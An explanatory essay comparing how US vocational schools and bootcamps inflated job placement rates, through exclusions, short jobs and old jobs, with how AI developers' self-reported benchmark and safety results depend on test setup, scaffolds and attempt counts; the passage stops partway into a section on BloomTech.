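# What inflated job placement statistics teach about trusting AI developers' own evaluation results

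## What do a job placement rate and an AI test score have in common?

A job placement rate is the share of a school's graduates whom the school counts as having found a job, usually in their field and within a set time. In the United States, vocational schools, law schools and coding bootcamps (short, intensive, usually for-profit programming courses) have used these rates to attract students, and some published badly inflated ones. AI developers publish similar statistics about their models. When Anthropic, OpenAI or Google releases a new model, it also releases test results, mostly from tests it ran itself. Customers, investors and governments rely on those results to judge what the model is good for and how dangerous it might be.

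Schools' job placement figures have a long history of complaints, audits, lawsuits and rewritten definitions, while AI test results in their present form are only a few years old. That difference is the reason to compare them, even though a graduate's first job has little to do with a model's score on a programming test.

### Who pays for vocational schools, and who oversees them

Much of the tuition that US vocational schools collect comes from federal grants and loans to their students. The Congressional Research Service's *Eligibility for Participation in Title IV Student Financial Aid Programs* (2024) puts this aid, across all kinds of college, at $114.1 billion for the 2023 fiscal year. About 5,900 institutions took part, 38% of them for-profit. To receive the money, a school needs a licence from its state, certification from the federal Department of Education, and the approval of an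 accreditor, a private body that sets standards for schools and inspects them. A for-profit school must also draw at least 10% of its tuition revenue from non-federal sources. The Department can conduct programme reviews and financial audits, as New America's *The Facts on Federal Accountability* (2025) notes, but accreditors do most of the day-to-day judging of quality. Some experts told GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, that accreditors may hesitate to use their strongest sanction, expulsion, because it would threaten a school's access to federal aid. Most coding bootcamps are outside this system. Their students pay cash, borrow privately or sign income-share agreements (contracts to pay tuition later as a share of income), and the state licence is the main official check.

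### The placement rate as a fraction

A placement rate is the number of graduates a school counts as placed, divided by the number of graduates it includes in the calculation. The result depends on who counts as placed, which graduates are included, which jobs qualify, and the deadline for finding one. Accreditors set these rules for the schools they approve, and the rules vary between accreditors.

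Accreditors differ on which graduates count as placed. The *Completion and Job Placement Policy* (2024) of ACCET, which accredits career and continuing education, requires a graduate to have worked for 30 days in a paid position related to the training. The *Placement Rate Methodology* (2016) of ACCSC, another accreditor of career schools, is looser about duration. The job must last "a reasonable period of time", and a single day's work does not qualify. ACCSC also counts graduates who already had a job when they graduated, if the training helped them keep it or qualify for promotion. ACCET accepts part-time and temporary work if the graduate signs a statement saying they are satisfied with it.

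Excluding people from the count shrinks the denominator. ACCSC excludes graduates who have died, gone to prison, deployed with the military or become too ill to work, along with foreign students who have gone home and anyone who continues in higher education at least half-time. ACCET lets graduates waive the school's help in finding work, and a school may exclude up to 15% of its graduates on that ground. Students who drop out never enter the denominator, because accreditors track completion separately. ACCET's benchmarks are 67% for completion and 70% for placement. A programme that exactly meets both benchmarks places about 47 of every 100 people who start it, and fewer if some of them sign waivers.

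Whether a job qualifies depends mostly on whether it is in-field, meaning related to the training. In ACCET's example, a graduate of a course for licensed vocational nurses who works as a nursing assistant or home health aide does not count as placed. ACCET allows graduates 120 days after graduation to find a job and complete the 30 days in it.

The Department of Education's *Accountability in Higher Education and Access Through Demand-Driven Workforce Pell* (2026) contains the newest definition of a placement rate. It lets students spend Pell Grants, the main federal grants for low-income students, on courses that last at least 8 but less than 15 weeks. Such a course must have a placement rate of at least 70%, which the state governor certifies from wage records and similar data. Through the 2028–29 award year, any job in the second quarter after the student leaves counts. After that, the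 job must be in the occupation the course prepares for, or in a comparable one that is high-skill, high-wage or in demand. Students can be left out of the rate only for death, disabling illness, military service of more than 30 days, or prison.

An invented example shows how much these choices matter. Suppose 100 students finish a medical assistant course. Within 120 days, 48 have worked for a month as medical assistants, and 6 more find such work soon afterwards. Another 16 take jobs in shops and restaurants, 12 go to college full-time and don't work, and 18 have no job. Everyone who found work still has it six months after the course ends.

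| Rule | Numerator | Denominator | Placement rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| In-field job within 120 days, no exclusions | 48 | 100 | 48% |
| In-field job at six months, no exclusions | 54 | 100 | 54% |
| In-field job within 120 days, college students excluded | 48 | 88 | 55% |
| In-field job at six months, college students excluded | 54 | 88 | 61% |
| Any job at six months, no exclusions | 70 | 100 | 70% |

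Nobody has lied in any row of this table. The last row roughly follows the federal rule through 2028–29, which the course just passes. Under the stricter federal rule that follows, the same graduates would give the course a rate of about 54%, and it would fail.

### The AI test score as a fraction

Most published AI scores come from benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule, used to compare AI models. The score is typically the share of tasks the model solves. Here too, four choices largely determine the score: which model is tested, which tasks are used, what counts as a success, and how many attempts are allowed. The test setup is everything besides the model that affects the score (prompts, tools, number of attempts, computing budget, grader). *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), a guide from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement,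 Evaluation and Science, a group of government evaluators, uses "evaluation protocol" for much the same thing.

It can also be unclear which model a score describes. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) announced two products built on one underlying model, with safeguards lifted in some areas for Mythos. When a user of Fable 5 raised certain sensitive topics, an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answered instead. Anthropic reported that this happened in under 5% of sessions on average, but the share could be much higher on a benchmark of biology questions, and the score would then partly reflect Opus 4.8's answers. Most developers also let users choose how long a model reasons before it answers, and more reasoning generally raises the score.

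Dropping the tasks that went badly raises an AI's average score, just as leaving graduates without jobs out of the denominator raises a placement rate. What counts as a success depends on the grader. A program can check the answers to some tasks, but for others, such as essays or research plans, evaluators often use a second AI model as the judge. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science advises them to compare a sample of that model's verdicts with human ones.

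An AI test score depends on how many attempts the model gets, much as a job placement rate depends on how long graduates have to find work. Suppose a model has a 30% chance of solving each task in a benchmark on any one attempt, and that attempts are independent. With one attempt per task, its expected score is 30%. If the evaluator gives it five attempts and counts the task as solved when at least one succeeds (pass@5), the expected score is 1 − (1 − 0.3)⁵, or about 83%. A reader who sees only that figure cannot tell that the model fails 70% of its attempts. If at least three of the five attempts must succeed, the expected score is about 16%.

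An AI test score also depends on the scaffold, the program that gives a model tools and manages its steps during long tasks. In *SWE-Test* (2026), a benchmark for finding software vulnerabilities, the Chinese model Kimi-K2.6 solved 3.7% of tasks in a neutral scaffold and 16.7% in its developer's own. The comparison covered only two models, though both did better in their developers' scaffolds. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (2026) tested whether the same models rank in the same order under different scaffolds. On a scale where values near 1 mean close agreement, the results ranged from 0.15 on one web browsing benchmark to 0.85 on a benchmark of reproducing published research, with a wide margin of error at the low end. On some benchmarks, changing the scaffold can therefore change which model appears to be the best. This does not make the higher Kimi score wrong, and it may well matter more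 to a customer who will use the developer's scaffold, but the customer needs to know which scaffold a reported score came from.

### Capability results and safety results

A capability result measures what a model can do, such as how many programming tasks it completes. A safety result concerns either how the model behaves, such as whether it deceives its user or helps with a dangerous request, or whether its abilities fall below the developer's threshold for danger. Results about thresholds often come from capability tests, so the same score can be a capability result or a safety result depending on how the developer uses it.

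Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 contains both kinds. A system card is the document in which a developer reports a model's tests and risks at release. Anthropic judged that the model could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known chemical or biological weapon, but that it fell short of the next threshold, at which it would functionally replace rare experts. Results on the company's standard behaviour tests were mixed compared with the previous model. Anthropic also reported the strongest overall cybersecurity abilities of any model it had released, which could help a customer defend a network but could also help an attacker who got hold of the model.

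Test setups affect safety results too. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (2026) compared six models queried directly and run inside scaffolds, and found that scaffolding's effect on measured safety varied with the benchmark.

Judgments about thresholds are least like a placement rate, because there may be no single fraction to recompute. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, a review of a later system card, the writer Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) described Anthropic's process as gathering a lot of data and then deciding by "vibes". He thought most of the decisions were good but disputed one about the automation of AI research. He also wanted to know what score would have triggered the next biological threshold.

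Buyers usually see the capability results first, in the launch announcement. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) opens with what the models achieved in testing, including solutions to two open problems in black hole physics. It soon gives the price, $8 per million tokens (word fragments) of input and $40 per million of output, and covers safety separately further down. The launch post for Fable 5 made a broader claim near the top, that the model was "state-of-the-art on nearly all tested benchmarks". Such claims are like the single job placement rate a school advertises, and the system card is like the full report behind that rate.

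System cards can include work by outside evaluators. The one for Mythos 5.2 has a summary by METR (2026), a nonprofit that tests AI models. It found the model substantially better than Fable 5.1 on tasks with checkable answers. METR was not paid and approved the final text, but Anthropic had the chance to review and edit the summary first.

### A seller that measures its own product

Schools and AI developers both measure their own products, the resulting numbers help sell those products, and buyers cannot easily check the numbers before committing.

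To check a school's placement rate, a prospective student would have to track down last year's graduates and ask them where they work. Most students find out what the course was worth only after they have paid the tuition and spent months studying. The accreditor ACCET allows schools to use verified placement figures in public, and it puts a programme on warning when its rate falls to 56% or below. A school with a low rate risks losing applicants and, eventually, its standing with the accreditor. Similarly, an AI developer's capability scores bring in customers and investors, and its threshold results help determine which safeguards a model needs before release.

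AI buyers have one advantage over students because they can try a model on their own work for a month and cancel. Outside firms also test models. Artificial Analysis' *Claude Fable 5.2 (max)* lists a cost of $26.54 and a time of about 44 minutes per task for running the firm's own set of tests on that model. A testing company can afford that, but a small customer would hardly repeat it for every model on the market. A trial also reveals much more about capability than about safety. A month of use will show a company whether the model writes decent code, but it probably won't show how the model behaves in rare situations, and it certainly won't show whether the model could help someone build a weapon.

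AI developers also have more freedom than accredited schools to choose how they measure results. Accredited schools must use their accreditor's definition, even if it is flawed. In January 2026, NIST, the US standards institute, introduced a voluntary draft guide for AI evaluations. Its announcement, *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, describes consistent practices as "only beginning to emerge".

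The school cases in this comparison were chosen because the schools got caught. They include Heald College, a for-profit chain that the Department of Education accused in 2015 of misstating its placement rates, and BloomTech, a coding bootcamp that the federal consumer finance regulator sanctioned in 2024. Because investigators obtained the records, such cases show how a placement rate can be distorted, often in great detail. They don't show how often this happens, since schools that counted honestly and schools whose inflated rates went unnoticed leave no court files. The cases can therefore help readers recognize methods that might inflate an AI result, but not estimate the odds that a particular result is inflated.

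## How did schools turn weak results into high placement rates?

Heald College had 12 campuses in California, Hawaii and Oregon, and belonged to Corinthian Colleges, a for-profit company. In April 2015 the U.S. Department of Education (2015) announced that Heald had misstated 947 placement rates, and fined the company about $30 million. According to the Department, Heald had paid agencies to hire its graduates for a few days, counted jobs that were unrelated to the training or began before the graduates enrolled, and left many graduates out of the calculation. Corinthian disputed the findings.

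The 947 are published rates, not programmes or students, so a programme that published a new rate every year could account for several of them. The law firm Ballard Spahr's (2015) summary of the Department's letter to the company lists 464 rates from before October 2012, 482 from after it, and one false report to an accreditor.

Nearly all of these techniques either count more people as placed or leave people out of the total, and few require anyone to make up a job.

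### Jobs that lasted a day or two

Heald paid temporary staffing agencies to hire its graduates to work on Heald's own campuses. The graduates did things like moving computers and organizing cables, sometimes for only two days, and Heald recorded them as placed in their field.

Career Education Corporation, a for-profit company with more than 90 campuses in 2012, got other firms to provide the short jobs. The New York Attorney General's *Assurance of Discontinuance* (2013), the settlement that ended the state's investigation, traces the practice to a change in company policy. Until September 2008, staff could verify a job only after the graduate had worked for three or five days. After that, they could verify it on the first day. Some staff then began to count graduates of health courses who had worked at a single one-day health fair, and asked health companies to sponsor fairs so they could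 count many graduates at once. At one New York campus, staff recorded 101 placements this way in the year to June 2010. Senior managers at headquarters encouraged the practice. The company neither admitted nor denied the findings.

The graduates did work at those fairs, so an inspector who checked only whether the jobs existed would have found nothing wrong. But a prospective student would not take "placed" to mean a single day of work at a health fair, so the settlement changed the definition. Under its standard rule, the company could count an ordinary job only if it was permanent, paid and at least 20 hours a week, and only after the graduate had worked in it for at least 18 days.

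### Unrelated jobs and old jobs

One Heald campus recorded a 2011 accounting graduate as employed in her field based on a food service job at Taco Bell that she had started in June 2006. Another campus counted a business administration graduate as employed in her field based on a seasonal job as a shipping clerk at Macy's. She told the Department that the job had ended before she graduated.

Staff at Career Education Corporation counted criminal justice graduates who worked in shops and accounting graduates who worked as secretaries as placed. One criminal justice graduate processed parking ticket data for a private company, which staff called a job in a related field because the duties included dealing "with the courts". The New York Attorney General found that in some other cases staff put false information about a graduate's duties in the file.

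The parking ticket entry exaggerates something that was more or less true, while an invented duty is a false record, but someone might easily go from one to the other. Whether a job is "related" to a course is a matter of judgment, and at these schools the people making that judgment needed the placements. The settlement tried to limit their discretion. A job had to require the programme's skills as a "predominant component", unless it was on a published list of titles for the programme or the graduate had already held it and attested that the training had helped. The settlement gave examples of jobs that would fail this test, such as retail sales for criminal justice graduates and reception work for medical assistants.

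The Taco Bell job was also an old one, and Heald counted many old jobs as placements. According to Corinthian's own data, more than a third of the 2012 graduates whom Heald reported as placed in their field had started the job before January 2012, and more than a quarter had started before January 2011. The Department interviewed some of these graduates, who said that the jobs were unrelated to their studies and that the Heald course had brought them no promotion or extra responsibility.

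It can be reasonable for a school to count a job that a graduate already had. A bookkeeper who takes an accounting course to keep her job or move up has benefited from it, and accreditors such as ACCSC accept such cases. But a reader who sees a high placement rate will probably assume that the course led to the jobs. One career college, WVJC, addresses this by publishing two rates for each programme, one that includes graduates who were already working in the field and one that excludes them.

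| WVJC programme (2023–24 graduates) | Rate including jobs held before graduation | Rate without them |
|---|---|---|
| Business administration | 79% | 50% |
| Business administration/accounting | 100% | 67% |
| Healthcare administration | 75% | 50% |
| Cybersecurity | 73% | 64% |
| Nursing | 92% | 92% |

Excluding existing jobs lowered the accounting placement rate from 100% to 67%. The graduates who held those jobs must still be in the denominator, because removing them from both the numerator and the denominator would have left the rate at 100%. Excluding existing jobs made no difference in nursing, probably because few people work as nurses before they qualify. Either rate could be reported honestly, but Heald published only one rate per programme and did not say that it included existing jobs.

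### Graduates left out of the count

One of Heald's medical assisting programmes claimed a placement rate of 100%. It had 89 graduates. Heald recorded 51 of them as placed and classified the other 38, almost 43%, as unavailable for employment. The calculation was:

51 ÷ (89 − 38) = 51 ÷ 51 = 100%

With all 89 graduates in the denominator, the rate is 51 ÷ 89, or about 57%.

Heald classified every graduate it did not place as "unavailable" and excluded them. In a class of 89, at least a few people would probably look for work and fail to find it, but Heald reported none. This suggests that staff labeled graduates "unavailable" because they had no job, although the Department's announcement does not describe the 38 cases individually.

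The 57% may slightly understate the programme's placement rate. Some of the 38 may have been ill, in the military or continuing their education, and most accreditors would let a school exclude them. ACCET now sets a 15% limit on excluding graduates who waive help in finding work. If that limit had applied to all of Heald's exclusions, the school could have removed at most 13 people from the class, giving a rate of 51 ÷ 76, or 67%, which is still far below 100%.

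A criminal justice programme at Heald went further, classifying almost 60% of its graduates as unavailable, and also claimed a 100% placement rate. Even if all the remaining graduates had proper jobs in the field, they made up only a little over 40% of the class.

Each exclusion raises the rate less than a false placement does. In the medical assisting programme, where 51 out of 89 graduates counted as placed, one extra placement would lift the rate by 1.1 percentage points and one extra exclusion by about 0.7. But a school has to name an employer to claim a placement, while to exclude a graduate it only has to give a reason why they aren't looking for work, which is much harder for an outsider to disprove.

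A school can also combine these techniques to reach a 100% placement rate without inventing any jobs. In the hypothetical class of 100 medical assistants from the previous section, 54 had in-field jobs after six months and 16 worked in shops and restaurants. If the school counts the shop and restaurant jobs as in-field and lists the other 30 graduates as unavailable, it can report 70 placements among 70 graduates.

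In earlier publications, Heald disclosed that its placement rate left out graduates who had "deferred" employment, but it dropped this explanation from the rates on its website. According to Ballard Spahr, the Department called the omission "particularly egregious" because the earlier wording proved that Heald knew how to describe its method properly.

Other schools put the exclusion in the claim itself. DeVry, a large for-profit university, advertised that 90% of its graduates who were "actively seeking employment" found work in their field within six months. New York's attorney general found this claim misleading, as the law firm Constantine Cannon (2017) reported. A careful reader can tell from the wording that the rate excludes some graduates, but not how many.

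### Employers that hired nobody

Some schools' records were simply false. In the clearest case, Corinthian Colleges admitted in its *Statement Regarding Everest College, Arlington Mid-Cities Campus* (2010) that three employees at a Texas campus of Everest, another of its chains, had conspired with two business owners to fake placements between December 2007 and April 2010.

One of the businesses, Alexus Dutchess, claimed to have hired 176 graduates in medical assisting and medical billing, but it had no employees apart from its owner. The other, a mail-order pharmacy called Paramount Services, claimed to have hired 119 pharmacy technicians but had hired seven. Together they reported 288 false hires, the same number of graduates Corinthian said the scheme involved.

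Paramount's version was the more careful of the two. It had brought all 119 graduates in for a short unpaid tryout, so any graduate an inspector called would at least have recognized the company's name. The inspector would have uncovered the fraud by asking about her wages, but not by asking only whether she had been to Paramount.

Corinthian said that the three employees had acted alone. One of them said in a sworn statement that nobody above her had ordered or encouraged the scheme, and the company dismissed all three. This account comes from the company's own investigation, and Corinthian had an obvious interest in blaming only a few people. But admitting to the fake placements was against its interest, so the admission is good evidence that they happened, regardless of who knew about them.

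A school can also lie about how it checked its figures. Heald claimed on its website that employers or graduates had confirmed the placements. HuffPost, citing the Department's findings, reported that in many cases only Heald's own career services staff had confirmed them. The false claim did not raise the placement rate, but it gave readers a reason to trust a number they might otherwise have questioned.

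Finally, a school can keep accurate figures and advertise different ones. BloomTech promised placement rates of up to 86% while its internal figures were closer to 50%, according to the CFPB, the federal consumer finance regulator.

### How far off were the published rates?

In November 2015 the Department published more findings about Corinthian, this time on Everest and WyoTech, a chain that mainly taught vehicle repair and other trades. *Department of Education and Attorney General Kamala Harris Announce Findings from Investigation* (2015), a joint announcement with California's attorney general, covered campuses that had served about 85,000 students. For each programme listed, it gave both the rate Corinthian gave students and the rate the Department had recalculated from the company's records.

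Two of the comparisons became well known. Everest's online associate degree in accounting, taught from Brandon, Florida, had a published placement rate of 92% in 2010, but the recalculated rate was 12%. The medical assistant diploma at Everest's West Los Angeles campus had a published rate of 85% in 2012 and a recalculated rate of zero.

NPR, the US public radio network, described the 12% and the zero as the "true" rates, but the Department was more careful. According to a note in the California list, *Recalculated Placement Rates for Brick and Mortar Everest and WyoTech Campuses*, the new rates correct for records the Department found "false, materially incomplete or otherwise inaccurate". A graduate who found a good job but whose file lacked the necessary proof might therefore not have been counted as placed. The zero is damning because none of the school's placements survived the Department's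 review, but it doesn't show that nobody in the class found work. A separate rate that Everest published on its website for the same West Los Angeles programme, also 85%, fell only to 62%.

Most gaps were smaller than the best-known ones, but they grew between 2010 and 2011. The California list contains 99 rates dated July 2010, and for 53 of them the recalculated rate was within ten points of the published one. Of the 97 rates dated July 2011, only 15 were that close, and about half were off by more than 30 points. Every programme on the list has some gap, so the Department probably left out those whose published rates were accurate, which makes the list a poor guide to the average across Corinthian's programmes.

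Some published rates hardly changed from one year to the next. At Everest's San Bernardino campus, all seven published rates dated July 2013 are identical to those dated July 2012, while the recalculated rates are much lower. The dental assistant diploma's published rate stayed at 68% while its recalculated rate fell from 56% to 4%. The campus may have inflated its rates by reusing old figures for a new class, but the Department's list doesn't give a reason. At WyoTech's Fremont campus, eight of nine published rates also stayed the same from 2011 to 2012, but the recalculated rates rose, in one automotive programme from 29% to 68%. Such large swings are another reason to be careful with any single recalculated rate.

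Career Education Corporation's corrected rates came from its own later attempts to verify its placements. For 2009–10, its campus in Melville, New York, had published a rate of 70%, and the corrected rate was 26.1%. For 2008–09, its New York City campus had published 65.7%, and the corrected rate was 42.1%. Because the company did this checking itself, an outside reviewer's strictness about missing paperwork cannot fully explain the gaps.

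Corinthian rejected the findings on Heald. Its spokesman, Joe Hixson, told HuffPost that the Department had relied on "faulty data and analyses discovered and disclosed more than 18 months ago". He called the case "highly technical, unsubstantiated allegations" and pointed to Heald's more than 150 years of educating students. Inside Higher Ed reported that the company also planned to appeal. Corinthian had shut down by the time the Department published the Everest and WyoTech rates.

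The denial is somewhat credible for the recalculated rates, which depend on which records the investigators accepted. It is much less credible for the specific examples from Heald, because the start dates of the old jobs came from Corinthian's own data and the exclusion of 38 of 89 graduates can be checked by arithmetic. Hixson's statement, as quoted in the press, did not explain why an accounting graduate's job at Taco Bell counted as work in her field.

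### Flatiron School's employment rate and average salary

Flatiron School, a coding bootcamp in New York, charged $12,000 to $15,000 for a 12- to 16-week classroom course. In the first half of 2017, its website claimed that 98.5% of its students found employment within 180 days of graduating and graduates earned an average of $74,447.

In October 2017, the state's attorney general announced a settlement with Flatiron (*A.G. Schneiderman Announces $375,000 Settlement With Flatiron Computer Coding School*). The 98.5% placement rate included apprentices, contract workers and self-employed freelancers as well as full-time salaried employees, and some of them had worked for less than twelve weeks. The average salary covered only graduates with full-time jobs, who made up 58% of classroom graduates and 39% of online graduates. Flatiron had also operated without a state licence for almost four years.

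Either figure could mislead a reader, and together they were more misleading because they described different groups of people. Someone who saw them side by side would naturally conclude that almost everyone who finished the course got a job, and that those jobs paid about $74,000. Suppose that the full-time workers among the classroom graduates earned the advertised average, and that the other 42% averaged $30,000 (an invented number) from freelance and part-time work. The average for all classroom graduates would then be about $55,800. Students could not work this out from Flatiron's salary claim, because it excluded the freelance and part-time workers.

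Flatiron published a longer report on its graduates, overseen by outside auditors, that separated full-time from part-time work. Johnson (2017), in *Who's Holding Coding Bootcamp Accountability Accountable?*, describes how the school took the 98.5% from this larger set of data and advertised it alone. Technical.ly's *Why the Flatiron School landed in hot water* found that nearly half of the students in the July 2017 edition had received offers for something other than a full-time position. The report contained that caveat, but the summary on Flatiron's website did not highlight it.

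A Flatiron spokesperson told Johnson that the attorney general's office had "found nothing wrong with the data in our outcomes reports" and had only asked for clearer labels. That may be right. In its official announcement, the office called the website claims "inflated", but its specific complaints were all about what Flatiron failed to disclose "clearly and conspicuously", and it didn't accuse the school of making up any jobs. However, the announcement doesn't mention the longer report, and Johnson writes that the attorney general had not scrutinized it. So the state established fault in the headline figures, while the accuracy of the underlying data rests on Flatiron's word and on its auditors.

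The longer report also had a problem with its denominator. According to Campus Technology's *Jobs Report* (2017), 456 students had graduated from the New York programmes in the period that the July edition covered, but the 97% employment rate applied only to about 310 "job-seeking" graduates. The graduates whom Flatiron counted as employed were therefore roughly two-thirds of the class. Some of the others may well not have wanted a new job, but 97% is still a strange figure to give for a class when the calculation leaves out about a third of it.

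Under the settlement, Flatiron may count a graduate in non-permanent work as employed only if the work is paid, takes at least 20 hours a week, and is "anticipated" to last at least three months. Wherever the school advertises its employment rate and average salary, it must also explain how it calculated them and which graduates each figure covers.

This standard is fairly lenient. A half-time contract that is expected to last three months still counts as much as a permanent job. Career Education Corporation's settlement had been stricter about freelancers and contract workers, whom the company could count only after they had worked 135 hours. Flatiron mostly had to change its labelling. It could still publish a rate that combined different kinds of work, as long as it disclosed what the rate included.

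### False records, slanted definitions and undisclosed methods

These practices went wrong in different ways, and each takes different evidence to catch. With a false record, the school records or advertises something untrue, such as a job that never existed. To catch one, an outsider has to contact the graduate or the employer, or obtain the school's internal figures.

When a school slants its definition of a placement, its records may be accurate, but it counts jobs that hardly any prospective student would call a placement. Calling employers won't do much to expose this, because they will confirm that the graduate worked there. Someone has to check what each job on the list was and how long it lasted.

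When a school's method is undisclosed, its rule for calculating the placement rate may be defensible, but the school doesn't state the rule where readers see the number. Often the school can fix this just by describing the method in full or by adding a second figure calculated the other way, like the one WVJC provides.

Some cases fit more than one heading. Heald did not tell readers about its two-day agency jobs, but the table treats them as a slanted definition because disclosure would hardly have made them real placements. The Taco Bell job is close to a false record, since no sensible definition of accounting work covers it.

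| What went wrong | Technique | Documented case | Effect on the figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| False record | Reporting hires that never happened | Everest Arlington: 288 graduates, two cooperating businesses | Adds to the numerator |
| False record | Inventing job duties | Career Education Corporation: false information in placement files | Adds to the numerator |
| False record | Claiming that graduates or employers had confirmed the jobs | Heald: often only its own staff had | None, but makes the rate look checked |
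| False record | Advertising a higher rate than the internal one | BloomTech: up to 86% against about 50% | Replaces the real rate |
| Slanted definition | Counting jobs of a day or two | Heald: agency jobs on its own campuses; Career Education Corporation: 101 placements at health fairs | Adds to the numerator |
| Slanted definition | Calling unrelated jobs in-field | Heald: an accounting graduate at Taco Bell | Adds to the numerator |
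| Undisclosed method | Counting jobs that began before the course | Heald: over a quarter of 2012 placements began before 2011 | Adds to the numerator |
| Undisclosed method | Excluding graduates as unavailable | Heald: 38 of 89 medical assisting graduates | Shrinks the denominator |
| Undisclosed method | Mixing freelance and short contract work with full-time jobs | Flatiron: 98.5% employed | Adds to the numerator |
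| Undisclosed method | Averaging the salaries of full-time workers only | Flatiron: $74,447, covering 58% of classroom and 39% of online graduates | Leaves out everyone without a full-time job |

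## Why did schools keep using figures they knew were wrong?

DeVry and BloomTech both had worse job placement figures than the ones they advertised. Their reasons are unusually well documented because investigators and journalists obtained internal records from both companies. Staff at DeVry warned for years that people misunderstood its claim that 90% of job-seeking graduates found work in their field, but the company kept the claim because a corrected figure would have impressed fewer applicants.

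### How 90% became DeVry's main selling point

In 2007 DeVry surveyed prospective students about what they wanted from a college and identified three "key drivers": degrees that employers value, job opportunities, and accreditation. The U.S. Department of Education later examined DeVry's emails, manuals and marketing plans when former students applied to have their federal loans cancelled. Its memorandum traces the 90% claim from the 2007 survey onwards.

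A number much lower than 90% would have undercut DeVry's whole "We Major in Careers" advertising campaign. DeVry launched the campaign in January 2008 and internally nicknamed itself "Career Placement University". Its marketers thought viewers would need a "reason to believe" the promise of a career, and they chose the 90% figure. A planning document made the figure a "mandatory copy point" for new advertisements. DeVry put it on television, in magazines and on its homepage, and played it to callers on hold. Admissions advisers could click quickly through most of their standard presentation, but they had to read the employment slide word for word. DeVry used versions of the claim until the end of 2015.

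### How DeVry calculated the rate

After graduation, staff gave each graduate one of up to 29 codes, which fell into four groups. "Employed" covered anyone with a job, in-field or not, and "seeking" covered people who were still looking. "Net out" was for graduates who were unavailable for work, for example because of military service or further study. "Inactive" was for graduates without an in-field job who, in DeVry's view, were not really looking for one. The formula was:

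rate = graduates with in-field jobs ÷ (all graduates − net outs − inactive graduates)

DeVry invented these codes itself. No accreditor or regulator had prescribed them.

The numerator of DeVry's placement rate included graduates in what it called "old jobs", which they had accepted more than 120 days before graduating. From 2008 to 2012, 55% to 62% of the graduates DeVry counted as having in-field jobs held old jobs. DeVry admitted that almost a quarter of those it counted between 2010 and mid-2014 had started their jobs at least four years before graduating.

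The denominator left out many people who had looked for work. Staff excluded graduates who had searched for an in-field job, failed to find one and settled for something else. In deciding whether an unemployed graduate was inactive, they could also consider a failed drug test, "unrealistic" salary expectations or a lack of money for the search. One graduate told his adviser to stop calling because he would find his own job, and staff coded him as inactive the same week. Staff noted that another graduate "appears to be genuinely interested in finding employment in her field", but excluded her because her search did not meet the school's definition of an active one. Such exclusions removed between 7.5% and 15.4% of graduates each year.

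The Department of Education recalculated the placement rate by taking the old jobs out of both the numerator and the denominator, then putting the excluded job-seekers back into the denominator. The new rate averaged at most 57.9%.

An invented class of 100 graduates, with proportions close to DeVry's, shows how much each correction matters. Staff classify 16 graduates as net outs and 12 as inactive. That leaves 72 graduates, of whom 65 have jobs in their field and 7 are still looking. Of the 65 jobs, 38 are old and 27 are new.

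| Calculation | Numerator | Denominator | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeVry's formula | 65 | 72 | 90% |
| Old jobs removed from both | 27 | 34 | 79% |
| Old jobs removed, inactive graduates restored | 27 | 46 | 59% |
| As above, but graduates with old jobs stay in the denominator | 27 | 84 | 32% |

The third row follows the Department's method. The last row is too harsh, because many people who kept an old job were presumably happy with it. But some had probably enrolled to find a better job and failed, and they belong in the denominator. The Department acknowledged that its method was generous to DeVry for this reason.

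DeVry had already made the first of these corrections privately. It calculated its rates for the 2010 to 2013 financial years without graduates' old jobs and got 74% to 82% for bachelor's degrees and 61% to 72% for associate degrees, but it did not advertise those figures.

### What DeVry's staff said about the claim

The company received complaints within a year of the campaign's launch. In a survey of 2008 alumni, one graduate called the 90% figure a "honey pot" and guessed that about as many students already had jobs when they started school. Marketing and career services staff put these complaints into a presentation and concluded that students "don't always read the fine print."

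Even senior people at DeVry misunderstood the figure, so careless reading was hardly the problem. The university's president thought it covered only graduates who had sought the school's help, and the director of career services had to explain that it also included people who already had their jobs.

Several DeVry employees objected. The senior director of brand marketing wrote that the company "certainly don't want to be heavily promising something we really don't deliver". The director of regulatory compliance called the claim misleading without proper disclosures, and said that only about 60% of all graduates had jobs within six months. According to an internal memorandum, the New Jersey campus's rate was 90% by DeVry's definition but 69% with inactive graduates included, and such gaps left the company open to criticism.

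In a slideshow answering employees' questions, DeVry said it tracked how many graduates had found new jobs and how many had kept old ones, but that reporting only new jobs "takes a lot of wow out of the 90% claim". The director of career services told the president that the company had looked at the issue several times, and that leaving out old jobs would make its statistics "decline significantly". DeVry therefore had the data for a better figure but chose not to publish it because it was lower.

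The target also put pressure on the staff who kept the records. One executive wrote that they felt "compelled" to talk passive graduates into signing forms listing a status that "may not be entirely accurate". If that happened often, even the Department's recalculation rests partly on bad data.

In November 2010, ABC News reported that many of the graduates counted in DeVry's statistic had jobs to begin with, and called the claim "grossly misleading". DeVry issued a press release defending the claim and kept using it for another five years.

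### DeVry's defence

DeVry disputed that its 90% claim described only new jobs. It said the figure was an employment rate, and that its students were either adults who wanted to keep the in-field jobs they already had or people looking for new ones. Some advertisements did say in small print that the "active job market" included people who had jobs before graduation. When a vice-president asked about placement statistics, one employee corrected the wording, saying "We don't use the 'P' word".

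A school can fairly count jobs that graduates already held if it says so, but DeVry's advertisements implied that the jobs were new. In one television commercial, students stuck job offer letters to a wall while a narrator gave the 90% figure and said the letters were all "just from last year". The defence also doesn't justify the exclusions, since someone who applies for accounting jobs but takes other work has been "actively seeking employment" in any ordinary sense.

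DeVry's method was unusual as well. The Department surveyed the rules of 22 state agencies and accreditors and found that 16 either made schools separate old jobs from new ones or barred them from counting jobs that began more than six months before graduation. Eighteen did not allow exclusions like DeVry's inactive codes.

The claim seems to have influenced students, though it is hard to tell how many. The Department read a random sample of 1,100 of the roughly 20,000 applications for loan relief it had received by August 2021. It estimated that 53% to 60% of applicants who had enrolled in the relevant years based their request on the 90% claim. The share among all DeVry students may be lower, because these applicants were seeking relief and some had heard about a government lawsuit over the same claim.

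### BloomTech's 86%

BloomTech is an online coding bootcamp that Austen Allred co-founded in 2017 as Lambda School. Most of its early students signed income-share agreements. A graduate who earned at least $50,000 a year in a related job paid the school 17% of their income for 24 months, up to a total of $30,000.

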